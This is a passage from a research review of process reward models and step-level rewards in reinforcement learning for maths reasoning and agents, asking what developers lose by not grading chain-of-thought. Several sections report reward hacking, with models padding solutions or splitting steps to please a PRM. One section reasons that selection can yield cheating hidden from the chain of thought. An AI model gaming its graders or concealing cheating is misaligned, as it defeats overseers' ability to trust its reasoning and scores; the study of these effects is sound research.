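Among solutions that reached the right answer, the experts found a flawed step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest set, which includes Olympiad problems. A right answer is therefore much weaker evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems than on the grade-school problems Uesato and colleagues used.

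Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used this test to compare sources of step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Like Zheng and colleagues, they belong to the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from sampled completions, another language model's judgement, and the people who labelled PRM800K.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
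|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRMs that were better at finding errors were slightly worse at picking answers, and none beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-N counts only final answers, so a strict PRM scores lower when it rejects a right answer with a flawed derivation. A completion can also recover from a wrong step and reach the right answer, which makes the wrong step look correct. Several published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, so they behaved much like ORMs.

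To fix this, the team kept only the solutions for which the completions and the language model identified the same step as the first error. This discarded about 60% of the data and produced much better PRMs. The best one, with 72 billion parameters, picked a right answer on 69.3% of problems, against 68.9% for an ORM of the same size. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 74.7% of problems. The PRM's lead over the ORM was 0.4 points, compared with almost 6 in Lightman and colleagues' experiment. The two leads aren't directly comparable, because a PRM has less room to improve on an ORM when choosing among eight solutions than among 1,860. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) also reports that a PRM's lead grows with the number of candidates, but generating 1,860 solutions to every question would be too expensive for most products.

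Much of the gain from best-of-N comes from making more attempts. In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a PRM that writes an analysis before judging each step. Using it to choose among attempts raised average accuracy on six maths datasets by 8.6 points over a single attempt, but a majority vote among eight attempts alone raised it by 7.0 points. When they used PRMs to choose each step while the model was writing the solution, nine of the ten PRMs they tried did worse than the majority vote.

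PRMs also tend to be less reliable away from their training data. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that PRM scores tracked correctness more closely on datasets the PRMs had trained on. Still, *ContextPRM* (2025) reports a 6.3% improvement over majority voting in subjects not closely related to maths.

### A step checker trained only on outcomes

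Step labels are expensive, but *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) showed that a checker can do well without being trained on them. Its method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), trains a model to read a solution, reason about it, label each step and predict whether the final answer is right. The model earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) notes that an earlier system, RL Tango, also trained a step checker from outcome rewards.

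TIPS relies on the link between sound steps and right answers. Let Z be the checker's written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D whether the answer is right, and R what the checker can tell before it starts reasoning. Fan and colleagues prove that

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information that the checker's reasoning contains about the steps. The right side is the checker's initial uncertainty about the answer, minus one term for its error rate P_e and another for any uncertainty about the answer that would remain if it knew which steps were sound. Suppose the checker initially considers two answers equally likely (1 bit), it is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the last term is 0.1 bits. Its reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. This minimum is too low to ensure that the checker can locate the first error in a long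 solution.

The measured gain was much larger than that bound suggests. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter checker improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. The best Qwen PRM, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3, and OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 with only a prompt. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes from its experiments that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench. TIPS is a strong counterexample, but it depends on the checker reasoning before it labels the steps. When Fan and colleagues had a similar model output its labels directly, training improved its score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned first.

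Better error-finding again did little to improve selection. When choosing among eight solutions, the trained checker reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for the same model without the training and 67.8% for majority voting. The training raised the ProcessBench score by 25 points but the share of right answers by only half a point. Reading the solutions clearly helped, since even the untrained checker beat majority voting by 5 points, but a capable model could already do this when prompted.

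TIPS can also fail where outcomes are easy to guess. One weaker model kept getting better at predicting whether answers were right, while its ability to locate errors peaked and then declined. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools, average gains in finding the first error were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. This is because an agent may fail by leaving something out, in which case there is no clearly wrong step to find.

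A developer who doesn't grade reasoning could train such a checker without breaking that rule, because the reward depends on the checker's verdict, not its chain of thought.

### Keeping the gain without training on it

The same developer can use any of these scorers at answer time, even on private reasoning, as long as the model doesn't train on the scores. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), for example, a scorer reads a model's thinking trace on a law-school admissions test and predicts how likely the trace is to lead to the right answer.

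Generating eight attempts per question instead of one is a 700% tax by Leike's measure of extra inference, not counting the compute needed to score them. A developer who already samples several answers and takes a vote only has to add the compute for scoring. More attempts also give a flawed scorer more chances to pick a wrong but convincing solution. On the easiest fifth of Lightman and colleagues' problems, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, though the PRM did not.

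Uesato and colleagues measured how much training on the selected solutions improved single answers. Their model got 41.1% of problems wrong when it gave one answer to each. Training on solutions filtered only by their final answers reduced this to 35.0%. Using the PRM to choose each step of the training solutions reduced it to 34.4%, and choosing whole solutions with the ORM reduced it to 31.2%. Reading the reasoning during training thus lowered the single-answer error rate by up to 3.8 points compared with filtering by final answers. With 96 answers and a PRM to choose among them, the model that had trained on PRM-selected steps got 12.9% wrong, against 14.1% for the model without that training, so selection alone provided most of the benefit.

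Training a model on the selected solutions would also bring back the pressure on its reasoning. Suppose a model is honest in 60% of its attempts, cheats openly in 20%, and cheats without mentioning it in its reasoning in the other 20%. If a scorer rejects only the open cheating, 75% of the remaining attempts are honest and 25% contain hidden cheating. A model that learns to imitate them will cheat 25% of the time instead of 40%, but none of its cheating will show in its chain of thought. The scorer still affects which reasoning the model learns to write, even though there is no explicit reward. To avoid this, a developer has to keep the selected solutions out of later training data, or choose the training examples with a scorer that can't see the chain of thought.

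## Gains from step-level rewards during reinforcement learning

Researchers measure the effect of step-level rewards by training copies of a model on the same problems with the same algorithm and giving step rewards to only one copy. In published comparisons on maths problems, that copy is usually one to three percentage points more accurate. A developer who doesn't use step rewards might forgo less than this, because most of the experiments have weaknesses that could inflate the gain.

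Five studies make the comparison in different ways. *VeriGate* (Agrawal and colleagues) uses a process reward model (PRM) only on problems where every attempt fails. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a PRM to find the first mistake in a wrong solution, then rewards the steps before it. *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has a much stronger language model mark every step. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compares each calculation with a reference solution, so it needs no model as a judge. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) tried many kinds of step reward on deduction puzzles, and none worked.

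| Study | Model (billions of parameters) | Task | Outcome reward only (%) | With step rewards (%) | Difference (points) | Judge of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palandye and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (0.5) | GSM8K | 53.8 | 63.7 | +10.0 | Match with reference solutions |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (1.5) | Six maths benchmarks | 24.8 | 27.8 | +3.0 | PRM (7) |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (7) | Six maths benchmarks | 42.0 | 43.6 | +1.6 | PRM (7) |
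| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (3) | AIME | 6.6 | 9.6 | +3.0 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Liu and colleagues, first-error rewards | Qwen3 base (4) | Eight maths benchmarks | 33.7 | 35.4 | +1.7 | PRM (7) |
| Liu and colleagues, first-error rewards | Qwen3 base (8) | Eight maths benchmarks | 36.6 | 38.0 | +1.4 | PRM (7) |
| Liu and colleagues, first-error rewards | Qwen3 (4) | Eight maths benchmarks | 42.9 | 44.8 | +1.9 | PRM (7) |
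| Liu and colleagues, deduction puzzles | Three Qwen models (0.6 to 3) | Two puzzle sets | 50 to 78 | No design helped | No scores given | Language model, rules or entropy |

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. The VeriGate scores are unweighted averages over its six benchmarks, and all differences are calculated from unrounded scores.

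Except in the puzzle study, the models in these experiments wrote no private notes, so the step rewards graded only submitted work. A developer who leaves reasoning ungraded may also grade submitted work, so the differences estimate the forgone gain only if grading private notes would help about as much. In the puzzle study, the models reasoned in a separate block before answering, and the step rewards failed.

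Some of the reported percentages are relative gains, and others are differences in percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improves average accuracy by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. These figures are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. On AIME, the larger model solved one more problem out of 30, which raised its accuracy from 6.7% to 10%. That is a 50% relative gain, and it contributes about 8 points of the 12% average. The same model didn't improve at all on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions. Elsewhere, the same paper uses a percent sign for differences in percentage points. Yang and colleagues avoid relative figures because such figures exaggerate gains when accuracy is low.

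### A PRM that acts only when every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all attempts at it fail. Agrawal and colleagues measured how often this happened before training and after one pass through the training problems with ordinary GRPO.

| Model | Problem set | All attempts failed, before | All attempts failed, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 1.5 billion | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
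| 7 billion | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

Outcome rewards therefore left most of these problems as useless for training as before. VeriGate is meant to recover them. If some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, it is identical to GRPO. If all of them fail, a PRM from the Qwen team scores each step, and step j receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps:

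c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S,

where S is the number of steps in the attempt. VeriGate then subtracts the average of these sums over every step in the group and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in that step.

Suppose two failed attempts have three steps each, and the PRM scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, 0.3, 0.1. Adding each step's score to the scores of the steps after it gives 1.9, 1.0, 0.2 and 1.3, 0.4, 0.1, with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.65. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.68, 0.28 and −0.95 for the first attempt and 0.75, −0.64 and −1.11 for the second. Training therefore favours the first attempt's second step over the second attempt's, whereas GRPO would have provided no training signal from either.

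Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum in the group, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. A stock phrase that raises every attempt's scores equally therefore gives no benefit. The proof doesn't cover tricks that appear in only some attempts. Padding seems to be one of these, because the scores are never negative and each extra harmless step raises the sums of all the steps before it.

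Their tests on the smaller model help to separate the effect of the PRM from the effect of restricting when it acts.

| Training method | When the PRM acts | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Never | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO, which corrects a bias in GRPO | Never | 26.6 |
| Product of the PRM's step scores as the reward | Always | 10.0 |
| Product of the PRM's step scores as the reward | Only when all attempts fail | 26.7 |
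| VeriGate's step-level credit | Always | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | Only when all attempts fail | 27.8 |

The PRM helped here only when it was restricted to cases where the outcome reward gave no signal. With that restriction, even the crudest use of the PRM came within about a point of VeriGate, but both uses did worse than GRPO when the restriction was removed.

Dr. GRPO, which needs no PRM, achieves 1.8 points of VeriGate's 3.0-point gain. The remaining 1.2 points depend on a single benchmark, the AMC school competition, where VeriGate scored 27.7% and Dr. GRPO 15.7%. On the other five benchmarks, VeriGate averaged 27.8% and Dr. GRPO 28.8%. This experiment therefore gives little evidence that VeriGate improves the smaller model more than a good outcome-only algorithm does.

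Agrawal and colleagues also compared VeriGate with TreeRPO, which branches each attempt into a tree and scores intermediate steps by the outcomes of their branches. VinePPO does much the same with extra completions. Because TreeRPO bases credit on outcomes, it is close to the right baseline for measuring what developers give up. Starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths, VeriGate averaged 39.8% on three benchmarks and TreeRPO 37.2%. VeriGate led by 6.5 points on AIME and 2 points on another benchmark, but trailed slightly on MATH.

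In another test, both methods were trained only on the 2,969 MATH problems that still earned no reward after a pass of GRPO. GRPO averaged 14.9% on the six benchmarks and VeriGate averaged 24.7%, so the PRM did provide a useful training signal on these problems. But GRPO reached 24.8% when trained on the full set, which means that at this scale, putting the easier problems back helped about as much as adding a PRM.

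### How models exploit a PRM

When the product of the PRM's step scores replaced the outcome reward, the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K was 31%, compared with 71% under GRPO. The gap was much smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 40.9%, compared with 42.0% under GRPO. When Agrawal and colleagues trained on hard problems, the PRM's scores rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed almost flat, which is the usual sign of reward hacking.

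A second PRM, which was not used in training, gave further evidence that the smaller model trained on the product of scores had learned to write what one particular PRM scored highly. Its solutions averaged 0.51 from the PRM it had trained against but only 0.03 from the second. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Wrong solutions that earned high scores tended to be longer, with more steps, and overused certain stylistic words.

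It is doubtful that VeriGate's better score from the second PRM is a sign of better reasoning, as Agrawal and colleagues claim, because on the same problems VeriGate's model got 1.6% of answers right and the hacked model got 1.7%. The PRM is also least trustworthy on hard problems, which is where VeriGate relies on it. Its scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH, but it gave low scores to many correct solutions on the harder DAPO-MATH problems.

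Adding PRM scores to the outcome reward, rather than replacing it with them, can also hurt performance. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier method that mixes the average step score into the reward for each solution. It did worse than plain GRPO on all three of their models, by 1.9, 1.4 and 3.1 points. A second method, which gave a wrong solution more reward the later its first mistake came, did worse than GRPO on both base models and 0.2 points better on the third model.

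### Rewarding the steps before the first mistake

Process reward models (PRMs) are better at finding the first error in a solution than at giving each step a meaningful score. Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), a method from Liu and colleagues, therefore uses the PRM only to find that error. Correct solutions still earn 1. In a wrong solution, the tokens before the first bad step earn 0.5 and the rest earn 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average.

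Suppose one of four attempts is right and each wrong attempt is sound for its first third. The wrong attempts have an average reward of about 0.17, and the group average is 0.375. Tokens in the right solution get an advantage of 0.625, tokens in the sound openings get 0.125, and tokens after the mistakes get −0.375. If the reward depended only on outcomes, the group average would be 0.25 and every token in a wrong solution would get −0.25, including those in the sound openings. When more attempts succeed, the group average can rise above 0.5, the reward for a sound opening, and make the advantage of those tokens negative again. For the instruction-tuned model, Liu and colleagues therefore keep that advantage from falling below zero.

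Wrong solutions often begin with correct steps that prefix rewards can credit. In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the error came about a third of the way through. Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified tree of H reasoning steps where right answers are rare, outcome rewards require on the order of 2^H/H samples and prefix rewards only on the order of H, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 steps, that is roughly 50,000 samples versus 20. The measured gains of 1.4 to 1.9 points are far less dramatic, presumably because real problem sets include easier problems and real PRMs make mistakes.

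Another of their experiments is weaker evidence than it looks. On 8 of 30 AIME problems, a model failed all 32 attempts from scratch but succeeded at least once when it continued from the sound opening of a failed attempt. Each opening got 32 continuations, so a problem could get up to 1,024 further attempts. A model with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt has a 91% chance of failing 32 times in a row, but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The extra attempts alone could therefore explain much of the result.

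The model gamed even this narrow use of a PRM. It had to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and it learned to split one large step into many small ones so that more of its text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues stopped most of this by not rewarding the end of each error-free opening. The model had changed its written reasoning to suit the grader, although no one had asked for shorter steps and they did not improve its accuracy.

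Unlike the GRPO baseline, VPPO also doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That change needs no PRM, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the value of the step judgments. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the average gain comes from one competition, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%.

### Matching a reference solution

The ten-point gain comes from the smallest model and the simplest judge. Palandye and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, whose problems come with worked solutions. A program checks whether each calculation the model writes matches one in the reference, and the reward is

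R = λ × (correct steps / total steps) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0).

A penalty applies when a solution has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The weight λ ranged from 0 (outcomes only) to 1 (steps only).

| Weight on steps (λ) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8 |
| 0.1 | 49.3 |
| 0.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.1 |
| 1 | 63.7 |

Giving step scores a small weight worked worse than giving them none. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflicted. GRPO may be part of the cause, because it divides rewards by their spread within each group. If all five attempts at a problem fail, only the step scores differ, and the division cancels λ, the weight on those scores. A weight of 0.1 then has the same influence as a weight of 1. In groups with mixed outcomes it has little influence, so the model may follow different goals on different problems. This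 would explain why a 10% weight can have a large effect, but not why that run scored below the runs with the next lower and next higher weights. Chance differences between training runs could also account for a gap of 4.5 points.

In a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the solutions from the model trained on steps alone were logically well formed, compared with 40% after training on outcomes alone, 56% before any training and 60% with a 90% weight on steps. The abstract nevertheless reports that process-only training produced more valid steps. The number of steps in this model's solutions differed from the reference by about six and a half on average, and the qualitative examples were wordy and sometimes repeated steps. The share of steps that matched the reference was 64%, against 77% for the outcome-trained model and 79% for the untrained one. Training should have raised that share, since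 it was the reward. Either the small sample is unrepresentative or the measurement differs from the reward, and both possibilities make it hard to attribute the extra accuracy to better steps.

The two runs also use different information. The step reward draws on a full human-written solution, while the outcome reward uses only the final number. A developer who leaves reasoning ungraded could still fine-tune the model on the same solutions before reinforcement learning. Without a comparison to that approach, the ten-point difference reflects the value of having worked solutions at least as much as the value of grading steps.

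### When step rewards teach nothing

For their AIME experiment, Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 mark each step as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or uncertain. A step scores 1, −1 or 0 respectively, divided by the number of steps, but every step after the first incorrect one scores 0. The final answer carries six times the weight of the step marks. BoT-GRPO gives each token its own advantage and counts every solution equally, regardless of length.

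The rule about later steps was essential. Even with a strong judge, the model hardly learned under the other two scoring schemes, in which the judge marked each step in isolation or took its own earlier marks into account. Yang and colleagues conclude that a stable reward matters more than a rich one.

The successful scheme raised accuracy by 3 points, or about six of the roughly 187 test problems. Accuracy ranged from 8.3% to 10.4% depending on the weight given to the step-level rewards, which Yang and colleagues attributed to ordinary variance. That 2.1-point range is about two thirds as large as the gain, and each setting had only one training run.

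The largest reported gain, 8.1 points, is for solving a problem at least once in two attempts. The baseline figures for one, two and four attempts are 6.6%, 8.7% and 15.1%, which are inconsistent. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a second attempt adds p(1 − p) to the chance of at least one success, and each later attempt adds less. The third and fourth attempts together can therefore add at most twice what the second added, or 4.2 points, but here they add 6.4. The figures probably come from different samples or different stages of training, and the baseline for two attempts looks too low.

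The deduction puzzles in the study by Liu and colleagues should have suited step rewards. In one set, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of comparisons between menu prices, or answers "Unknown" if a needed comparison is missing. In the other, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. Under GRPO, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to every price puzzle, which gave them 50% accuracy and no correct prices.

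Liu and colleagues then tried to reward the steps. They divided the reasoning by sentence, by line or with explicit tags, and scored the pieces with a language model, with rules that checked intermediate values, and with measures of the model's own uncertainty. They also tried giving the answer and the reasoning separate rewards, and blending the two. None of these designs gave the models a useful signal on either task. The paper reports this in an appendix without scores, so readers can't tell how close any design came or how thoroughly it was tuned. Still, the rules that checked intermediate values were very similar to the method that gained ten points on GSM8K, which suggests that a step reward that works on one task may need a complete redesign for another.

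### Better credit without a judge

In the same puzzle study, Liu and colleagues found an outcome-based remedy, which was to train the models first on price puzzles with 5 variables and then on the full puzzles with 15. Accuracy on the full puzzles rose from 50% to 94% for the 3-billion-parameter model and to 97% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. These gains are far larger than any in the table of step rewards. However, the reward included a term for length, which a strict developer would have to drop or apply only to the submitted answer.

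An easy-to-hard curriculum works because the model sometimes solves the easier problems, which makes outcomes informative again. But the smallest model stayed at 50%, and the 3-billion-parameter model learned nothing when the easier puzzles had 8 variables instead of 5. Adding a known correct solution to each group of attempts was more reliable, helping all three models on both tasks, though it requires such solutions and trains the model to imitate them.

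Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, improved credit assignment using only the model's own attempts. Their method, Self-Conditioned GRPO (SC-GRPO), puts one of the model's correct solutions into the prompt and has the model re-read another attempt at the same problem. At each token it measures D, the divergence between the model's predictions with the correct solution in view and without it. Each token's share of the GRPO advantage is then multiplied by

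w = D / (D + c),

where c is usually the 75th percentile of D in the batch. If the correct solution makes no difference to the prediction, w is 0 and the token has no effect on training. If D equals c, w is 0.5. Routine words tend to get small weights, and points where knowing a solution matters get large ones.

On an 8-billion-parameter model, SC-GRPO averaged 47.4% over five benchmarks in maths, coding and computer tasks, compared with 39.4% for GRPO and 41.6% for DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO. Shan and colleagues report the improvement over GRPO as 8.1%, which here means percentage points. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 51.7% on AIME 2024 and from 34.2% to 42.1% on AIME 2025. The additional re-reading made each training step 2% slower on maths and 13% slower on code.

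The outcome alone determines whether training makes a token more or less likely, and the weight determines only by how much. No judge decides whether a step is good. Because the weights depend on the text, wording could affect how quickly a habit becomes more common, but as with VinePPO, a model gains nothing by hiding a cheat. A developer who leaves reasoning ungraded could reasonably accept these weights, although, unlike VinePPO's credits, they don't add up to a fixed total.

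Such a developer could not use the second part of SC-GRPO, a small bonus calculated from the text. When every attempt fails, the bonus goes to attempts that differ from another failed attempt. Shan and colleagues tested the two parts separately on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. GRPO scored 39.6%, the weights alone raised this to 41.4%, and adding the bonus raised it to 43.2%. So about half the gain on that benchmark comes without any reward based on the text. There is no such breakdown for maths, and the full 8-point average includes the bonus.

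PRIME, a method by Cui, Yuan and colleagues, also avoids step labels, but Yang and colleagues describe it as deriving process rewards during reinforcement learning itself, from a model trained on outcomes. This takes much less labor than human labeling and much less compute than repeated completions. Like AutoPSV's scorer, PRIME would be trace-based if used on a chain of thought.

### What could inflate the gains

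Most of these studies compare against plain GRPO, which is a weak baseline. Dr. GRPO closed more than half of VeriGate's lead at 1.5 billion parameters, and the weights in SC-GRPO added about 2 points on code. The gains from a PRM, 1.4 to 3 points, are similar in size. A PRM might improve on a better outcome-only method, or both might fix the same fault, in which case a developer who has one would gain little from adding the other. TreeRPO is the closest comparison available, but it covers only one small model.

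The comparisons also tend to match training steps rather than compute. As a rule of thumb, a model needs two arithmetic operations per parameter to read or generate a token and six to train on it. Generating a token and training on it takes a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 12 billion operations, and having a 7-billion-parameter PRM read that token takes another 14 billion. If VeriGate calls the PRM on 40 to 45% of problems, it needs roughly 50% more arithmetic than GRPO. Training time increases by less, because reading is faster than generating, and Liu and colleagues found that their PRM made each training step only about 10% slower. A judge such as Claude Sonnet 4 adds far more compute than a PRM. At equal compute, GRPO could have used larger groups or more problems.

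A strong judge may also pass on knowledge that the model lacks. Claude Sonnet 4 can recognise errors that a 3-billion-parameter model would never notice, so the smaller model learns some mathematics from its marks as well as which steps deserve credit. Leading developers would not get this benefit for their best model, because they have no stronger model to judge it. However, this transfer of knowledge is unlikely to explain all of the gains. VPPO's 7-billion-parameter PRM slightly improved an 8-billion-parameter model, VeriGate still beat GRPO on most benchmarks with a weaker PRM, and in Setlur and colleagues' experiments a 2-billion-parameter prover helped a model more than four times its size.

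Selection is harder to measure, but Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) show it unusually openly in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model write 50 reward functions, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each, and ranked the results on the GSM8K test set itself. The best combination scored 0.795 on their F1 measure, compared with 0.609 for three basic rewards. But the first ten functions averaged 0.596, slightly below the baseline, and the last ten averaged 0.632. A combination of five functions picked at random scored 0.047. The best combination averaged 0.785 when they retrained it three times, so its score wasn't a single lucky run. Still, they used the same questions to choose the winner and to measure its gain, and a reader who saw only the winner would greatly overestimate how much added rewards usually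 helped.

Similar selection can happen across a whole field. Suppose ten teams each test a step reward that has no effect, and their results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of the ten will show a gain of about 3 points. If only that team publishes, the literature will report a three-point gain from a reward that does nothing. The puzzle study's failures appeared only in an appendix to a paper about something else, and other failed attempts have probably not been published at all.

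### Model size and training length

The gains in the table generally shrink as model size increases, from 10.0 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 3.0 at 1.5 billion and at 3 billion, 1.7 and 1.9 at 4 billion, 1.6 at 7 billion and 1.4 at 8 billion. However, the studies differ in their tasks, judges and baselines, so comparisons within a study are more informative. VeriGate's gain fell from 3.0 to 1.6 points between its two models, though the larger one also had different training settings and a judge no bigger than itself. VPPO's gain fell from 1.7 to 1.4 points between base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, which is too small a change to mean much, and its largest gain, 1.9 points, was on the most capable of its three models. The evidence leans towards smaller gains for larger models, but it only covers models up to 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than leading systems.

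Larger models may gain less from step-level rewards because they succeed more often, which leaves fewer groups of attempts without a training signal. If so, the difficulty of the training problems matters more than the model's size. The 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 42% of MATH problems but on 79% of DAPO-MATH problems. A developer training a large model on problems it can barely solve could see as many groups without a signal as these small models did, and might gain as much from a reliable judge of partial progress.

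The effect of training length is even less settled. Palandye and colleagues trained for 580 steps, and Agrawal and colleagues for 800 to 900. In runs this short, a model that only learns faster can look like one that ends up better. BoT-GRPO reached its higher score in about half as many steps as GRPO, though Yang and colleagues treat their speed-ups as upper bounds. VPPO kept its lead on the 2025 AIME throughout its run. Neither result shows whether GRPO would catch up if trained for several times as many steps, which a developer with plenty of compute would need to know.

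## Grading visible steps, proofs and actions instead of hidden reasoning

Short maths problems suit outcome rewards because a program can check the answer and a model can make many attempts using little compute. Step-level feedback should matter more when an agent takes dozens of actions before anyone knows whether it succeeded, or when the work has no final answer to check. Developers who leave reasoning ungraded could lose most on these tasks, but they may still grade the visible work, such as taps, search queries, code and written proofs, which these tasks produce in large amounts.

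### Why outcomes teach less on long or open-ended tasks

An agent that must get every step of a task right, with a 90% chance at each, completes a 10-step task 35% of the time and a 30-step task 4% of the time. With GRPO and groups of eight attempts, about 3% of groups give no signal on the shorter task, compared with 71% on the longer one. Real agents can often recover from a wrong tap, so their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. But long attempts also take more compute to generate, so compensating with larger groups takes a lot of compute.

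GRPO gives every step equal credit, which also does more harm on long tasks. If an agent does everything right except save the file, GRPO discourages the correct steps too.

In their survey of how reasoning models learn, Yang and colleagues point out that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks can have several valid outcomes, whose quality may depend on context or long-term consequences. A learned judge can score this work, but the score is only a proxy for quality. Since there is no simple outcome reward, the developer needs a judge anyway and only has to decide what it may read.

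### Step rewards for agents

Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *StainFlow*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks on an Android phone, such as creating a note, pasting text into it and saving it. At each step the model receives a screenshot and chooses an action. A second model, the verifier, lists items that should appear on the screen during the task, such as the note-taking app and the new file's name, and checks every screenshot for them. A visible item gets a value equal to the verifier's confidence that it is there. Once the item disappears, its value falls at each step to 80% or 50% of what it was. The verifier also picks out key steps, which are those that establish something new and relevant to the task. The reward for step t is

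r_t = 0.4 p_t + 0.6 k_t,

where p_t is the weighted average of the items' values, and k_t is 1 for a key step and 0 otherwise. If p_t is 0.7, a key step earns 0.88 and any other step earns 0.28. Training combines these rewards with the ordinary outcome reward, so a failed attempt can still earn credit for the steps that made progress.

| Training | Verifier (billions of parameters) | Success on AndroidWorld (%) |
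|---|---|---|
| None | None | 48.3 |
| Outcome reward only | None | 54.3 |
| StainFlow | 9 | 60.3 |
| StainFlow | 27 | 62.3 |

StainFlow beats outcome rewards by 6.0 points with the smaller verifier and 8.0 with the larger one. The 3.2% in the paper's abstract is a relative gain over OS-Themis, an earlier step-reward method. Three rival methods also beat the outcome reward, by 1.7 to 6.0 points, which makes it less likely that the improvement is due to chance. Still, AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, so 6 points is seven tasks, and Hao and colleagues report no error bars. StainFlow also needs up to two verifier calls per step, so the comparison isn't at equal compute.

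The verifier relies mainly on screenshots, but its prompts also include the agent's raw response at each step as context, with an instruction never to treat it as proof. One prompt warns the verifier not to mistake text inside hidden reasoning for the submitted answer, so the raw response can apparently contain private reasoning. StainFlow therefore fails the swap test, because different reasoning could change the verifier's marks. A developer could fix this by replacing the response in the prompts with the action alone. Hao and colleagues didn't test that version, but it should work nearly as well, since the verifier already has to find its proof in the screenshots.

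*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave the reasoning a larger role. Its judge independently scores each step three times, giving 1 or −1 each time. The step's reward is the average of those scores added to the outcome score, which is also 1 or −1. A step that scores 1 all three times therefore earns 2 in a successful attempt and 0 in a failed one. The method also trains the judge during the run and rewrites tasks that are too easy or too hard.

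| Training | OSWorld (%) | ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 39.0 |
| Step and outcome rewards, fixed judge | 48.3 | 51.1 |
| The same, with the judge also trained | 49.6 | 55.6 |
| The same, with tasks also adjusted | 52.1 | 60.2 |

OSWorld consists of tasks on a desktop computer, and ALFWorld is a text game about household chores. The scores are for tasks similar to those in training. On unfamiliar tasks, the full method raised the success rate from 16.1% to 21.3% on OSWorld and from 44.9% to 63.6% on ALFWorld.

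These gains are over an untrained model, so they include whatever the outcome reward would have achieved alone. Wang and colleagues show the outcome-only runs as training curves, without final scores. Adding step rewards clearly helped in both settings, and rewards from the trained judge alone beat outcome rewards alone. The closest thing to a measurement of the step rewards' effect is a separate ALFWorld test, where accuracy was 48.0% with the step scores at a quarter of their usual weight and 54.1% at full weight.

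On both benchmarks, the judge received the agent's reasoning along with its action. The ALFWorld judge could approve a step only if the reasoning was present, relevant and free of contradictions. The model's chains of thought quickly grew longer during training. A developer who refuses to grade reasoning couldn't use this reward, although the judge's other criteria concern only whether the action was sensible and had the expected result. No run used those criteria alone, so we can't separate the value of judging actions from that of judging reasoning.

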